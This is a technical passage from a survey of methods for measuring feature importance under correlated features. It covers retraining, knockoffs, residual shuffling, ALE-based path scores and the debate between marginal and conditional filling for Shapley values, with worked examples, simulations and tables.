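Another way to measure what a feature contributes is to train a new model without it and see how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch compare this with two variants that keep the feature's column but fill it with shuffled values or conditional replacements before retraining.

Shuffling a column before retraining still creates improbable combinations, but they are now in the training data, so the new model can learn from them that the shuffled column is useless. The analyst then tests the new model on real records, so it never has to extrapolate far. The original and retrained models also have the same number of features, which Hooker and Mentch say makes for a better statistical comparison than dropping the column.

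The four-cell example allows an exact comparison of three methods. The outcome equals $x_1$, which agrees with $x_2$ in 90 percent of records, and the faulty model predicts 3 instead of 1 at (1, 0). The table gives the rise in mean squared error for $x_1$:

| Method | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| Shuffle among records with the same $x_2$ | 0.18 | 0.36 |
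| Drop $x_1$ and retrain | 0.09 | −0.11 |

Under a free shuffle, one wrong prediction more than quadruples the score. Under a grouped shuffle, the same wrong prediction still doubles the score, but the absolute error falls from 1.70 to 0.18. The grouped shuffle also reduces the correct model's score by almost two-thirds, even though that model has no extrapolation error to remove.

Retraining gives the faulty model a negative score because a model that uses only $x_2$ has a squared error of 0.09, while the faulty model's is 0.20. The lower error is a good reason to replace the faulty model, but the score doesn't measure how strongly that model responds to $x_1$. Retraining measures how much a feature helps a learning algorithm, so it is less useful for explaining a model that a hospital already has.

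Retraining can also take a lot of computation. The bicycle data that Hooker and Mentch used have 14 features, so scoring them all means training 14 more forests. Foote and Krizanc proposed their TRIP test partly to let analysts check whether they need such computationally demanding methods.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of features, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, so a knockoff of age would have the same relationship to weight and blood pressure as real age does. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting false discoveries. To measure a feature's importance, an analyst can replace it with its knockoff and see how much the model's error rises.

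*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of organ transplants, describes a related test by Watson and Wright. The test uses knockoffs to check whether adding a set of features to those already available improves predictions, and it works with any model.

Generating the copies is difficult because it requires a model of how all the features occur together. Hooker and Mentch describe the conditions for knockoffs as somewhat stricter than those for ordinary conditional replacement. If the model of the features is wrong, the copies can form improbable combinations too.

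### Shuffling what the other features can't predict

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo and colleagues, builds on a simpler idea, shuffling residuals instead of feature values. The analyst predicts a feature from all the others and subtracts the prediction from the actual value to get the residual. Shuffling the residuals across records and adding them to the predictions gives each record a new value that suits its other features. If a child's predicted age is 9 and the shuffled residual is +2, the new age is 11.

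On the original scale, this can still produce impossible values. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both uniform between 0 and 1 and linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.95. In a record where $x_2$ is 0.5, the expected $x_1$ is also 0.5, so an actual value of 0.655 leaves a residual of 0.155. In a record where $x_2$ is 0.95, the expected $x_1$ is 0.93, and adding that residual gives 1.09, which is above the maximum of 1.

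Borgonovo and colleagues therefore change the scale first:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores, by replacing each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the feature's normal score from the normal scores of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the predictions and shuffle the residuals across records.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions.
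5. Convert the results back to the original scale by matching percentiles.

In the example, the borrowed residual is 0.4 on the normal scale. Adding it to an expected score of 1.56 gives 1.96, which converts back to 0.975. The last step only changes the value's percentile, so no new value can fall outside the feature's observed range.

If the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores have a joint normal distribution, the method's new records have exactly the same joint distribution as the real ones. This is because residuals in a joint normal distribution are independent of the other features, so one record's residual can be used for any other record. Borgonovo and colleagues prove a matching result for knockoffs generated from normal scores.

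Not all features follow a Gaussian copula. When a sine and cosine encode the time of day, each cosine occurs with a positive and a negative sine that are equally likely, so the best prediction of the sine's normal score is zero. The residual is then the entire score, and shuffling residuals is the same as shuffling freely. Grouping records by cosine and shuffling the sine within each group works better, because records with a cosine near 0.7 have sines near 0.7 or −0.7, and either one gives a real time of day.

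The methods differ in what the analyst has to supply:

| Method | Extra model |
|---|---|
| Shuffle within groups | None for a random forest, otherwise a way to group records |
| Knockoffs | A model of the joint distribution of all the features |
| Shuffle residuals | A model that predicts each feature from the others |
| Drop or shuffle, then retrain | A new prediction model for each feature |
| Conditional replacement, then retrain | A model of each feature given the others, and a new prediction model |

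### Ten features and Boston housing

In the ten-feature simulation, shuffling $x_1$ or $x_2$ freely under the true rule gives each a score of 0.1667, whatever their correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues use a different standard, by which they calculate a correct score of 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. Both of their methods came close to this score for the linear model and the neural network, averaged over 50 runs. The random forest's scores varied more.

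Their reference values are slightly off. For $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, the reference score rises from 0.1667 to 0.1756 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ become correlated, but it should stay the same because these three features are independent of both. The other features with an effect show the same rise of about 5 percent, which probably comes from how Borgonovo and colleagues estimated the values. This error is too small to affect the comparison.

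The choice of standard changes the ranking. At 0.0332, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank below $x_7$, whose coefficient is only half as large as theirs.

Nobody knows the right scores for the Boston housing data. In the linear regression with products of features, shuffling residuals cut the score of ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, from about 220 to 0.72, and the score of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. Knockoffs left ZN's score at 54. After shuffling residuals, highway access and the tax rate became the two most important features, as they were in the neural network. The random forest's scores changed little, and its top features were the number of rooms and a measure of residents' social status.

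Borgonovo and colleagues don't explain why knockoffs left so much of ZN's score in place. One possible reason is that nearly three-quarters of the districts have a ZN of zero. With so many ties, the normal scores can't have a normal distribution, so neither guarantee applies.

The same regression produced the Shapley value of 448 for the tax rate of a house with a predicted value of 6.0, and its Shapley values for highway access went as low as about −400. The two features are strongly correlated, so the regression can give them huge opposite effects that nearly cancel for real houses. When one feature is filled in without the other, the effects no longer cancel.

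### Why correlated features score lower

The fall in importance follows from the arithmetic of conditional replacement, even when the model is perfect. Take a linear model whose features have a variance of 1, and let $x_j$ have a correlation of $\rho$ with one other feature. Replacing $x_j$ with $x_j'$ changes the prediction by $\beta_j(x_j' - x_j)$. In a free shuffle, the two values are independent draws from a distribution with a variance of 1, so the average squared change is $2\beta_j^2$. In a conditional replacement of normal features, both values come from a distribution with a variance of only $1-\rho^2$, and the average is

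$$2\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The share of the free-shuffle score that remains is therefore $1-\rho^2$:

| Correlation | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

Retraining doesn't avoid this. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that dropping, shuffling or replacing a feature and then retraining also gives a score proportional to its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. They call the fall in importance a "compensation effect", because the remaining features make up for the missing one.

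They suggest that analysts could correct for it by dividing the score by the unpredictable share. At a correlation of 0.9, dividing by 0.19 would restore the original score. At 0.99, the division would also multiply any estimation error by 50. The correction is exact only for linear models.

### Which importance is the right one?

Borgonovo and colleagues accept the lower score because they want to measure the information that a feature contributes and the others don't. They show that for a perfect model and squared error, conditional replacement gives twice the total index,

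$$\tau_j = E\big[\text{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

This measure comes from research on computer simulations. It is the variance that remains in the prediction once all the other features are known. If $x_2$ already provides most of the information $x_1$ could add, $x_1$ should get a low score.

Zhu and Apley call the low score an underestimate. They think a method should describe how the fitted model uses each feature, and raising $x_1$ by one unit changes a linear prediction by $\beta_1$ whatever the correlation. They especially worry about correlations that could weaken later. In the patients' records, for example, high blood pressure may nearly always go with old age. If doctors start treating older patients with a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model's response to blood pressure alone will matter much more than it did in the old data.

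That is a claim about the model, not about what the drug would do for patients. Zhu and Apley mention sailors who ate citrus fruit and avoided scurvy. A model that included citrus but not vitamin C would give citrus a large effect. Yet boiled citrus juice didn't protect the sailors, because boiling destroys the vitamin.

Debeer and Strobl think the right measure depends on the question. If a drug company has two new screening tests for a disease and can use only one, it should choose the test that predicts best by itself. If doctors already use an established test, the company should choose the new one that adds most to that test. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on the terminology of random forests, likewise calls it "not outright wrong" for features that merely accompany an influential one to get high scores.

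Zhu and Apley ask a different question from the two in the screening example. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + 0.5x_3$ and every feature has variance 1. The model ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, while $x_3$ is independent of both.

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much variance does the feature explain alone? | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| How much variance comes from its own term in the model? | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
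| How much does it add to the other features? | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each row is a correct answer to its question. In the third row, $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$, although the coefficient of $x_3$ is half as large. A hospital deciding which measurement it can stop taking should use that row. But a doctor who wants to know what affects the model's predictions needs the second row, because the third would be misleading.

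If the model were perfect, shuffling the feature freely would give the answer to the second question, apart from a factor of two. But free shuffling makes real models extrapolate, so Zhu and Apley wanted a score that has the same target but uses only points near the data.

Conditional replacement doesn't reliably answer the second question for Shapley values either. Zhu and Apley calculate the result of filling in missing features conditionally and averaging the squared Shapley values over all records. In this example, $x_1$ would score 0.39 and $x_2$ 0.20, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

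### A score built from ALE steps

An ALE curve averages the changes in prediction within each interval of a feature's values and then adds up the averages. Its variance could serve as an importance score, but averaging can hide interactions. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, where slopes of −5 and +5 cancel out, the ALE curve would be flat and the score zero.

Zhu and Apley keep the individual changes and join them into many curves:

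1. Calculate each record's change in prediction across its interval, as for an ALE curve.
2. Take one change from each interval and add them up from left to right to form a path. Repeat until every change belongs to a path.
3. Shift the paths so that they all equal zero at the same value, near the middle of the feature's range.
4. Calculate the variance of the heights over all the paths and all the records' values of the feature.

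In the simulation, half the paths would rise with a slope of 5 and half would fall with a slope of −5. The score would be 25 times the feature's variance, so the interaction would no longer be hidden.

The result depends on how changes from different intervals are joined into paths. One version sorts the changes in each interval by size and joins those of the same rank. This works for smooth models such as neural networks. A random forest's predictions contain many small irregular jumps, and sorting by size puts all the large jumps in the same paths, which inflates the score. The other version joins records with similar values of the other features. It splits the records in every interval at the median of one feature, choosing the feature that best separates large changes from small ones, and keeps splitting until each path has one record per interval.

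Zhu and Apley prove that, in theory, both scores are at least as large as the variance of the ALE curve, and equal to it only when the feature has no interactions. In that case, each score is the variance of the feature's own effect, $\text{Var}(f_j(X_j))$, however strongly the features are correlated. For a linear model with standardized features, this is $\beta_j^2$.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores based on ALE. The first squares each small change before adding them up, so for a linear model, doubling the number of intervals cuts the score to a quarter. Its values were far from their reference values. The second averages the squared slopes, and it gave the two correlated features scores no lower than those of the three independent features with the same coefficient. That disagrees with their own standard of 0.0332, but it is the result Zhu and Apley would want.

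### How the path-based score performed

Zhu and Apley first tested the score by training a neural network on each of 100 datasets. Each dataset had 200 records, two nearly equal features and an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, the same design Apley had used for ALE curves. The scores below are square roots, so they are in the same units as the predictions. The targets are 0.29 for $x_1$ and 0.30 for $x_2$. For permutation importance they are 0.41 and 0.43, because it has an extra factor of two before the square root.

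| Score | $x_1$: mean (standard deviation) | $x_2$: mean (standard deviation) | Dataset with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based ALE | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.20 and 0.38 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.30 (0.07) | 0.33 (0.13) | 0.69 and 0.005 |
| Permutation | 0.47 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.20 and 0.93 |

All three were reasonable on average, but an analyst normally has only one dataset. In the worst case, the Shapley scores would have made $x_2$ look almost unimportant. The networks fitted the real records about as well as is theoretically possible, so the extra variation probably came from extrapolation.

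The second simulation had 10,000 records and four features. The first three had effects of equal size, $x_1$ and $x_2$ also interacted, and $x_4$ had no effect. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was 0.9. Zhu and Apley fitted a neural network, gradient boosted trees and a random forest, each of which explained about 97 percent of the variance. The path-based scores here are from the version that joins similar records:

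| Feature | Path-based target | Network | Boosted trees | Forest | Permutation target | Network | Boosted trees | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| $x_2$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| $x_3$ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

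Permutation importance worked for the network but ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ for the forest. The path-based score ranked $x_3$ below both $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every model. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on records with independent features, the boosted trees and especially the forest extrapolated much less accurately than the network. The forest's permutation score was too high for one correlated feature and too low for the other, so extrapolation doesn't always inflate both scores.

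The version that sorts changes by size gave the forest scores of 2.17, 2.14, 1.77 and 0.21. The order was right, but all four were too high.

These simulations are good evidence that the path-based score reaches its target more reliably than a free shuffle does. They can't settle the dispute over the target, because Zhu and Apley chose the correct answers according to their own definition and left out conditional permutation, which they had rejected on theoretical grounds. Like ALE, the score has difficulty with yes/no features, so it would still be wrong for the faulty four-cell model.

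Zhu and Apley also analyzed 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals with a neural network. The working-day feature scored only 0.09 based on its ALE curve but 0.56 based on paths, a sign of a strong interaction. A further plot showed that rentals peaked at rush hour on working days but not on other days. Permutation importance also ranked this feature second, after the hour, so the methods mostly agreed here. The path-based score took about three seconds per feature on a laptop. In the larger examples, permutation importance took between ten seconds and a minute with 50 shuffles, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

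### Removing two features together

Scores for single features can't show what a correlated pair contributes together. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Dropping either one and retraining raises the squared error by 0.19. Dropping both raises it by the variance of their sum, which is 3.8, or ten times the total of the two separate scores. The path-based score is 1 for each feature, and their total of 2 is also well below 3.8.

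An analyst who saw two scores of 0.19 might discard both features and lose most of the model's accuracy. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know of. For the 14 features in their bicycle data, that would mean training 91 more models.

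## Whether answers to improbable inputs should count

To explain person A's prediction with Shapley values, a hospital has to choose which ages to substitute for A's own. In the earlier calculation, the substitutes came from everybody's records, and revealing A's real age lowered the prediction by 1.84 points. If the hospital instead uses only the ages of people with a similar weight and blood pressure, every substitute is nine, which is A's real age, so revealing it doesn't change the prediction.

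The first method relies partly on a prediction for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg, and researchers disagree about whether that prediction should count. The dispute is about how to calculate $v(S)$, the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Marginal filling draws the hidden features without regard to the known ones, while conditional filling draws values that fit them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

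Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the hidden features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

### The argument for marginal filling

Many analysts calculate Shapley values with a software package called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined the values with conditional filling. That was hard to compute, so they assumed independent features and used marginal filling as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation had been right all along and the definition was wrong. Their argument has four steps:

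1. The thing to explain is a program, whose inputs cause its output.
2. An input's contribution is the difference it makes when someone sets it to a given value.
3. Setting one input of a program leaves its other inputs alone.
4. The hidden inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, whatever the known ones are.

The third step depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. A doctor who learns that a patient is nine years old can infer that the patient is probably light, but typing 9 into the age field doesn't change the weight field.

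Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional filling for a related reason. They require that a feature the model never uses get a value of zero, a property they call Dummy. In one example, the model $f = y^2$ ignores $x$. Nearly all records have $(x, y)$ equal to (1, 1) or (1, 2), so the average prediction is 2.5, but one very rare record, (5, 5), has a prediction of 25. Learning either $x$ or $y$ is enough to identify that record, so conditional filling splits the difference of 22.5 equally between them and gives 11.25 to $x$, which the model never uses.

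Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional filling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They worry that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such attributions that a model depends on a feature it was forbidden to use.

The Dummy requirement rules out conditional filling, but marginal filling isn't the only method that meets it. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take all the hidden values from one chosen reference record, which also gives zero attribution to features the model doesn't use. Marginal filling amounts to averaging their method over many reference records.

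The first step of Janzing and colleagues' argument also leaves out the effects features have on each other, which a doctor might reasonably ask about. Growing older can raise a patient's blood pressure, even though changing the age field doesn't. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, proposes Shapley values that include such effects. For linear models with two correlated features, these causal values equal the marginal ones if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other.

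### The argument for conditional filling

The other side starts from what anyone can know about a trained model:

1. Training and testing only show how a model performs on inputs like the data.
2. Two models can agree on all such inputs and differ elsewhere.
3. If the model will only receive inputs like the data, those differences don't matter.
4. An explanation should therefore depend only on predictions for realistic inputs.

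Frye and colleagues make this case, and Aas and colleagues have developed ways to draw realistic values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports that Aas and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution, a Gaussian copula or the data, while Frye and colleagues use a neural network. Another reason for caution is that someone could deliberately shape how a model behaves on inputs far from the data to make its explanation misleading.

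The four-cell example, in which the correct model is $f = x_1$ and the faulty one predicts 3 instead of 1 at (1, 0), shows what conditional filling protects against. For a record at (1, 1), where both models correctly predict 1, the Shapley values are:

| Filling | Correct model: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Faulty model: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50, 0 | 0.95, −0.55 |
| Conditional | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.05 |

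With marginal filling, one error in a rare cell nearly doubles the value for $x_1$ and gives $x_2$ a large negative value. With conditional filling, the error changes neither value by more than 0.15. However, conditional filling gives $x_2$ a value of 0.20 even for the correct model, which ignores $x_2$.

### A feature that the model ignores

A linear model lets us consider the two issues separately because it has no extrapolation error. Let $f = \beta_1x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The model does not use $x_2$. Marginal filling attributes $\beta_1x_1$ to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

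With conditional filling, the expected prediction is 0 when neither feature is known and $\beta_1x_1$ once $x_1$ is known. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $\rho x_2$, so the expected prediction is $\beta_1\rho x_2$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\left(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\beta_1\rho x_2}{2}$$

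The mean squares of these values are $\beta_1^2(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2)$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}\beta_1^2\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, they are:

| Filling | Mean squared score of $x_1$ | Mean squared score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $\beta_1^2$ | 0 |
| Conditional | $0.39\,\beta_1^2$ | $0.20\,\beta_1^2$ |

Zhu and Apley object to these figures. The results can look even stranger for individual records. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 1, $x_1$ is 0.5 and $x_2$ is 1.5. The prediction is 0.5 above average, entirely because of $x_1$. But conditional filling gives $x_1$ a value of −0.18 and $x_2$ a value of 0.68, because someone who knew only $x_2$ would have expected an even higher prediction. The unused feature gets the value larger in magnitude in 36 percent of records.

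The conditional values make sense as a description of what an observer can learn about the prediction from each feature, but they don't describe how the model uses the features. This model's formula is equally simple everywhere, so the credit given to $x_2$ can't be a correction for unreliable predictions.

The argument for realistic inputs is strongest when the features are always equal. Janzing and colleagues use such a case against conditional filling. Their example has two yes/no features that always agree and a model $f = x_1$. For a record with two ones, conditional filling gives each feature 1/4, although the model ignores $x_2$. But the model $f = x_2$ would make the same predictions for every record that can occur, so a defender of conditional filling can reply that the two models should have the same explanations.

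At a correlation of 0.9, that reply is weaker, because an analyst can use real records to tell $f = x_1$ from $f = x_2$. When $f = x_1$, accumulated local effects give $x_2$ a flat curve while using only small changes near real records. An analyst who cares only about realistic inputs therefore doesn't have to use conditional filling or give credit to unused features.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

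Conditional filling is also hard to estimate. The simplest estimate averages the predictions for records that match the known values exactly. With continuous features, often the only match is the record being explained. Any one feature then identifies that record, so all the features get equal attributions, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar records helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the records have to be.

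A more sophisticated estimate can fail in the same way. Frye and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the first model's output when some features are hidden. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Chih-Kuan Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022; not the Yeh of Yeh and Ngo) prove that if this second model fits the training data as well as possible, it reproduces the exact-match average. They acknowledge that strong regularization, which limits how closely the model fits the data, may prevent this.

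An example with three independent features and the model $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ illustrates the problem. For the record (3, −3, 10), the prediction is 60, and the correct values are 30, 30 and 0 under either kind of filling. But no other record has an $x_3$ close to 10, so the estimate is based almost entirely on this record. With about 1,000 records, two estimates of the conditional values gave the irrelevant $x_3$ more credit than $x_1$ and $x_2$ received on average. One no longer had this problem with more than 10,000 records. The other, based on a second model, still gave $x_3$ too much credit with 100,000.

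### Multiplying predictions by density

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the joint density $p$. They fill in hidden features from a reference record $x'$, and multiply each prediction by the density of the resulting point:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

When predictions are weighted by the density $p(x)$, a wrong prediction at a very improbable point has almost no effect. If two models differ by at most $\varepsilon/p(x)$ at every point $x$, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Yeh and colleagues prove that neither the unweighted version nor conditional filling guarantees this. They also prove that their formula is the only one that meets a list of requirements, but several of those requirements already refer to the density.

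Take the record (1, 1) from the four-cell example, with (0, 0) as the reference and the cells' shares of the data as $p$:

| Method | Correct model: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Faulty model: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference record, unweighted | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Reference record, multiplied by density | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.15 |

The weighting limits the damage from the error, but it gives the unused feature almost as much credit as the used one, because changing $x_2$ changes the density even when it doesn't change the prediction. The weighted values add up to 0.45, although the prediction is 1 and the reference prediction is 0.

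Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that these values explain $f \times p$ rather than $f$. In their example, there are two independent standard normal features and the model is $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a value of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

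Another difficulty is that density depends on how a feature is scaled, as Le Lan and Dinh showed. Replacing a feature with its logarithm can therefore change these Shapley values even if the model makes the same predictions.

The advantage is speed. Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. Training the classifier took 74 seconds on a collection of images, compared with 2,976 seconds to train a second model for conditional filling.

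### Counting only predictions near the data

Taufiq and colleagues keep marginal filling but discard any filled-in point outside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v_Z(S) = \frac{E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\}\big]}{P\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big)}$$

The numerator adds up the predictions inside the region, and the denominator corrects for the points left out. (The general formula can also allow for features that affect each other.) The region might contain every point above a density threshold, or be the smallest region with, say, 99 percent of the probability. A larger region brings the values closer to marginal ones. Predictions outside the region have no influence on the values, and Taufiq and colleagues prove that no other filling distribution with this guarantee is closer to marginal filling.

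They compared the methods on 500 simulated records, using two normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and a correct model of $f = x_1$. They then added an error that applied only outside a region holding 99.9 percent of the probability. The table gives the share of records in which the irrelevant $x_2$ got the larger value, ignoring sign:

| Method | Correct model | Error outside the region |
|---|---|---|
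| Marginal filling | 0% | over 50% |
| Region-restricted | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional filling | over 30% | more than region-restricted |
| Multiplied by density | about 20% | more than region-restricted |

A model error outside the region that contains 99.9 percent of the data can affect many explanations because marginal filling often creates points there. The formulas for conditional values imply a share of 32 percent for the correct model, which agrees with the experiment.

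The region-restricted version did well here, but $x_2$ still gets some credit because of the region's shape. If $x_2$ is high, most points in the region also have a high $x_1$, so revealing $x_2$ raises the average prediction. This effect can be large when the region is narrow. Dropping both rare cells from the four-cell example gives each feature a value of 0.25 at (1, 1), whether the model is correct or faulty. This removes the error's effect on the attributions, but the attributions also no longer reflect the features' different roles in the model.

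When the time of day is encoded as a sine and a cosine, the region is a circle, and randomly combined values almost never fall on it. The denominator is then zero, so the value is undefined unless the analyst widens the circle into a band.

Both compromises give up some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive:

| Property | Multiplied by density | Region-restricted |
|---|---|---|
| The values add up to the prediction minus a reference prediction | No, they add up to a difference in prediction times density | Yes, but the reference is the average inside the region |
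| An unused feature gets zero | Only guaranteed if the density doesn't depend on it either | Only guaranteed if the region is a box, with separate limits for each feature |
| Interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit | Only guaranteed if they are also interchangeable in the density and the reference record | Only guaranteed if they are also interchangeable in the density and the region |
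| Adding two models adds their Shapley values | Yes | Yes |

Taufiq and colleagues defend giving an unused feature some credit. Suppose one model ignores $x_2$ everywhere, and another makes the same predictions inside the region but returns zero outside it, using $x_2$ to tell where the region ends. Because the two models agree inside the region, Taufiq and colleagues think it would be misleading to insist that $x_2$ get zero credit. Their position is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants to know which features appear in the model's formula.

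### Removing words from a text

For text, analysts often measure a word's importance by removing it and seeing how far the model's confidence falls. The shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. A common objection is that nobody can tell whether the fall came from losing the word or from the strangeness of the new text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing the word is clearly what caused the prediction to change.

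They themselves object because they think people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. For an unfamiliar input, though, the prediction may depend heavily on the model's random starting weights and its designer's choices. They imagine a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The explanation then depends on a prediction that the training data did little to determine.

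Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a word:

1. Stop the model from paying attention to the word.
2. Average the predictions over substitute words suggested by a language model.
3. Replace the word with a placeholder for a missing word.
4. Cut the word out and close the gap.
5. Replace the numbers that represent the word with zeros.

They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and deciding how two sentences were logically related. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured accuracy, assuming that a smaller drop meant a less unusual input. Blocking attention and using a placeholder worked best. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10 points worse than the placeholder for BERT on the film reviews.

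Substitute words, the closest equivalent of conditional replacement, regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. But accuracy isn't a fair measure of how realistic this method's inputs are, because a substitution can change the correct label. If a language model replaces "dreadful" with "delightful", the sentence is still ordinary, but the review is now positive and the original label is wrong.

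Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The training also changed the importance scores. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set whose removal reduced the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models but only 32 in the retrained ones. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. But the retrained models had also learned to answer from fewer words, which may explain part of the difference.

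Like other methods that involve retraining, this one can't explain a model that is already in use. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not remove all the influence of the random starting weights. The same approach would be riskier for tabular data. A nine-year-old's record with the age changed to 70 would keep the child's outcome, and the model would learn that elderly people who weigh 30 kg have a child's heart risk.

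### Matching the method to the question

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional filling depends on what the explanation is for, because marginal filling is "true to the model" and conditional filling is "true to the data".

Their example for marginal filling is an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average. The marginal ranking shows how to change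 the model's output, but it doesn't show applicants how to become less likely to default.

For conditional filling, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response by summing 40 of the genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Because conditional filling spreads credit across the group, its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

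Changing the model gave about the same benefit as conditional filling. The elastic net, another kind of regression, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and marginal filling on that model recovered the true genes about as well. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for conditional filling took six hours.

Spreading credit can also hide important differences between features. In another of their examples, the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and every feature of the record equals 1. If the features are independent, their attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, conditional filling gives them attributions of 2.45 and 2.55, although the coefficient of $x_3$ is 50% larger than that of $x_2$.

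*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal filling for models that use few features and conditional filling when inputs are highly correlated. That doesn't help with $f = \beta_1x_1$ at a correlation of 0.9, where both descriptions apply. It is more useful to start from the question. A hospital might have at least three:

| Purpose | Relevant inputs | Suitable methods |
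|---|---|---|
| Describing the data | Real records | Conditional Shapley values, or methods such as StratPD that use outcomes directly |
| Predicting how the model will behave on similar patients | Points near real records | Conditional averages for groups, ALE for small changes, region-restricted values for single predictions |
| Checking the model on rare or changed inputs | The unusual combinations that concern the hospital | Marginal Shapley values, ICE and PD curves, or direct tests |

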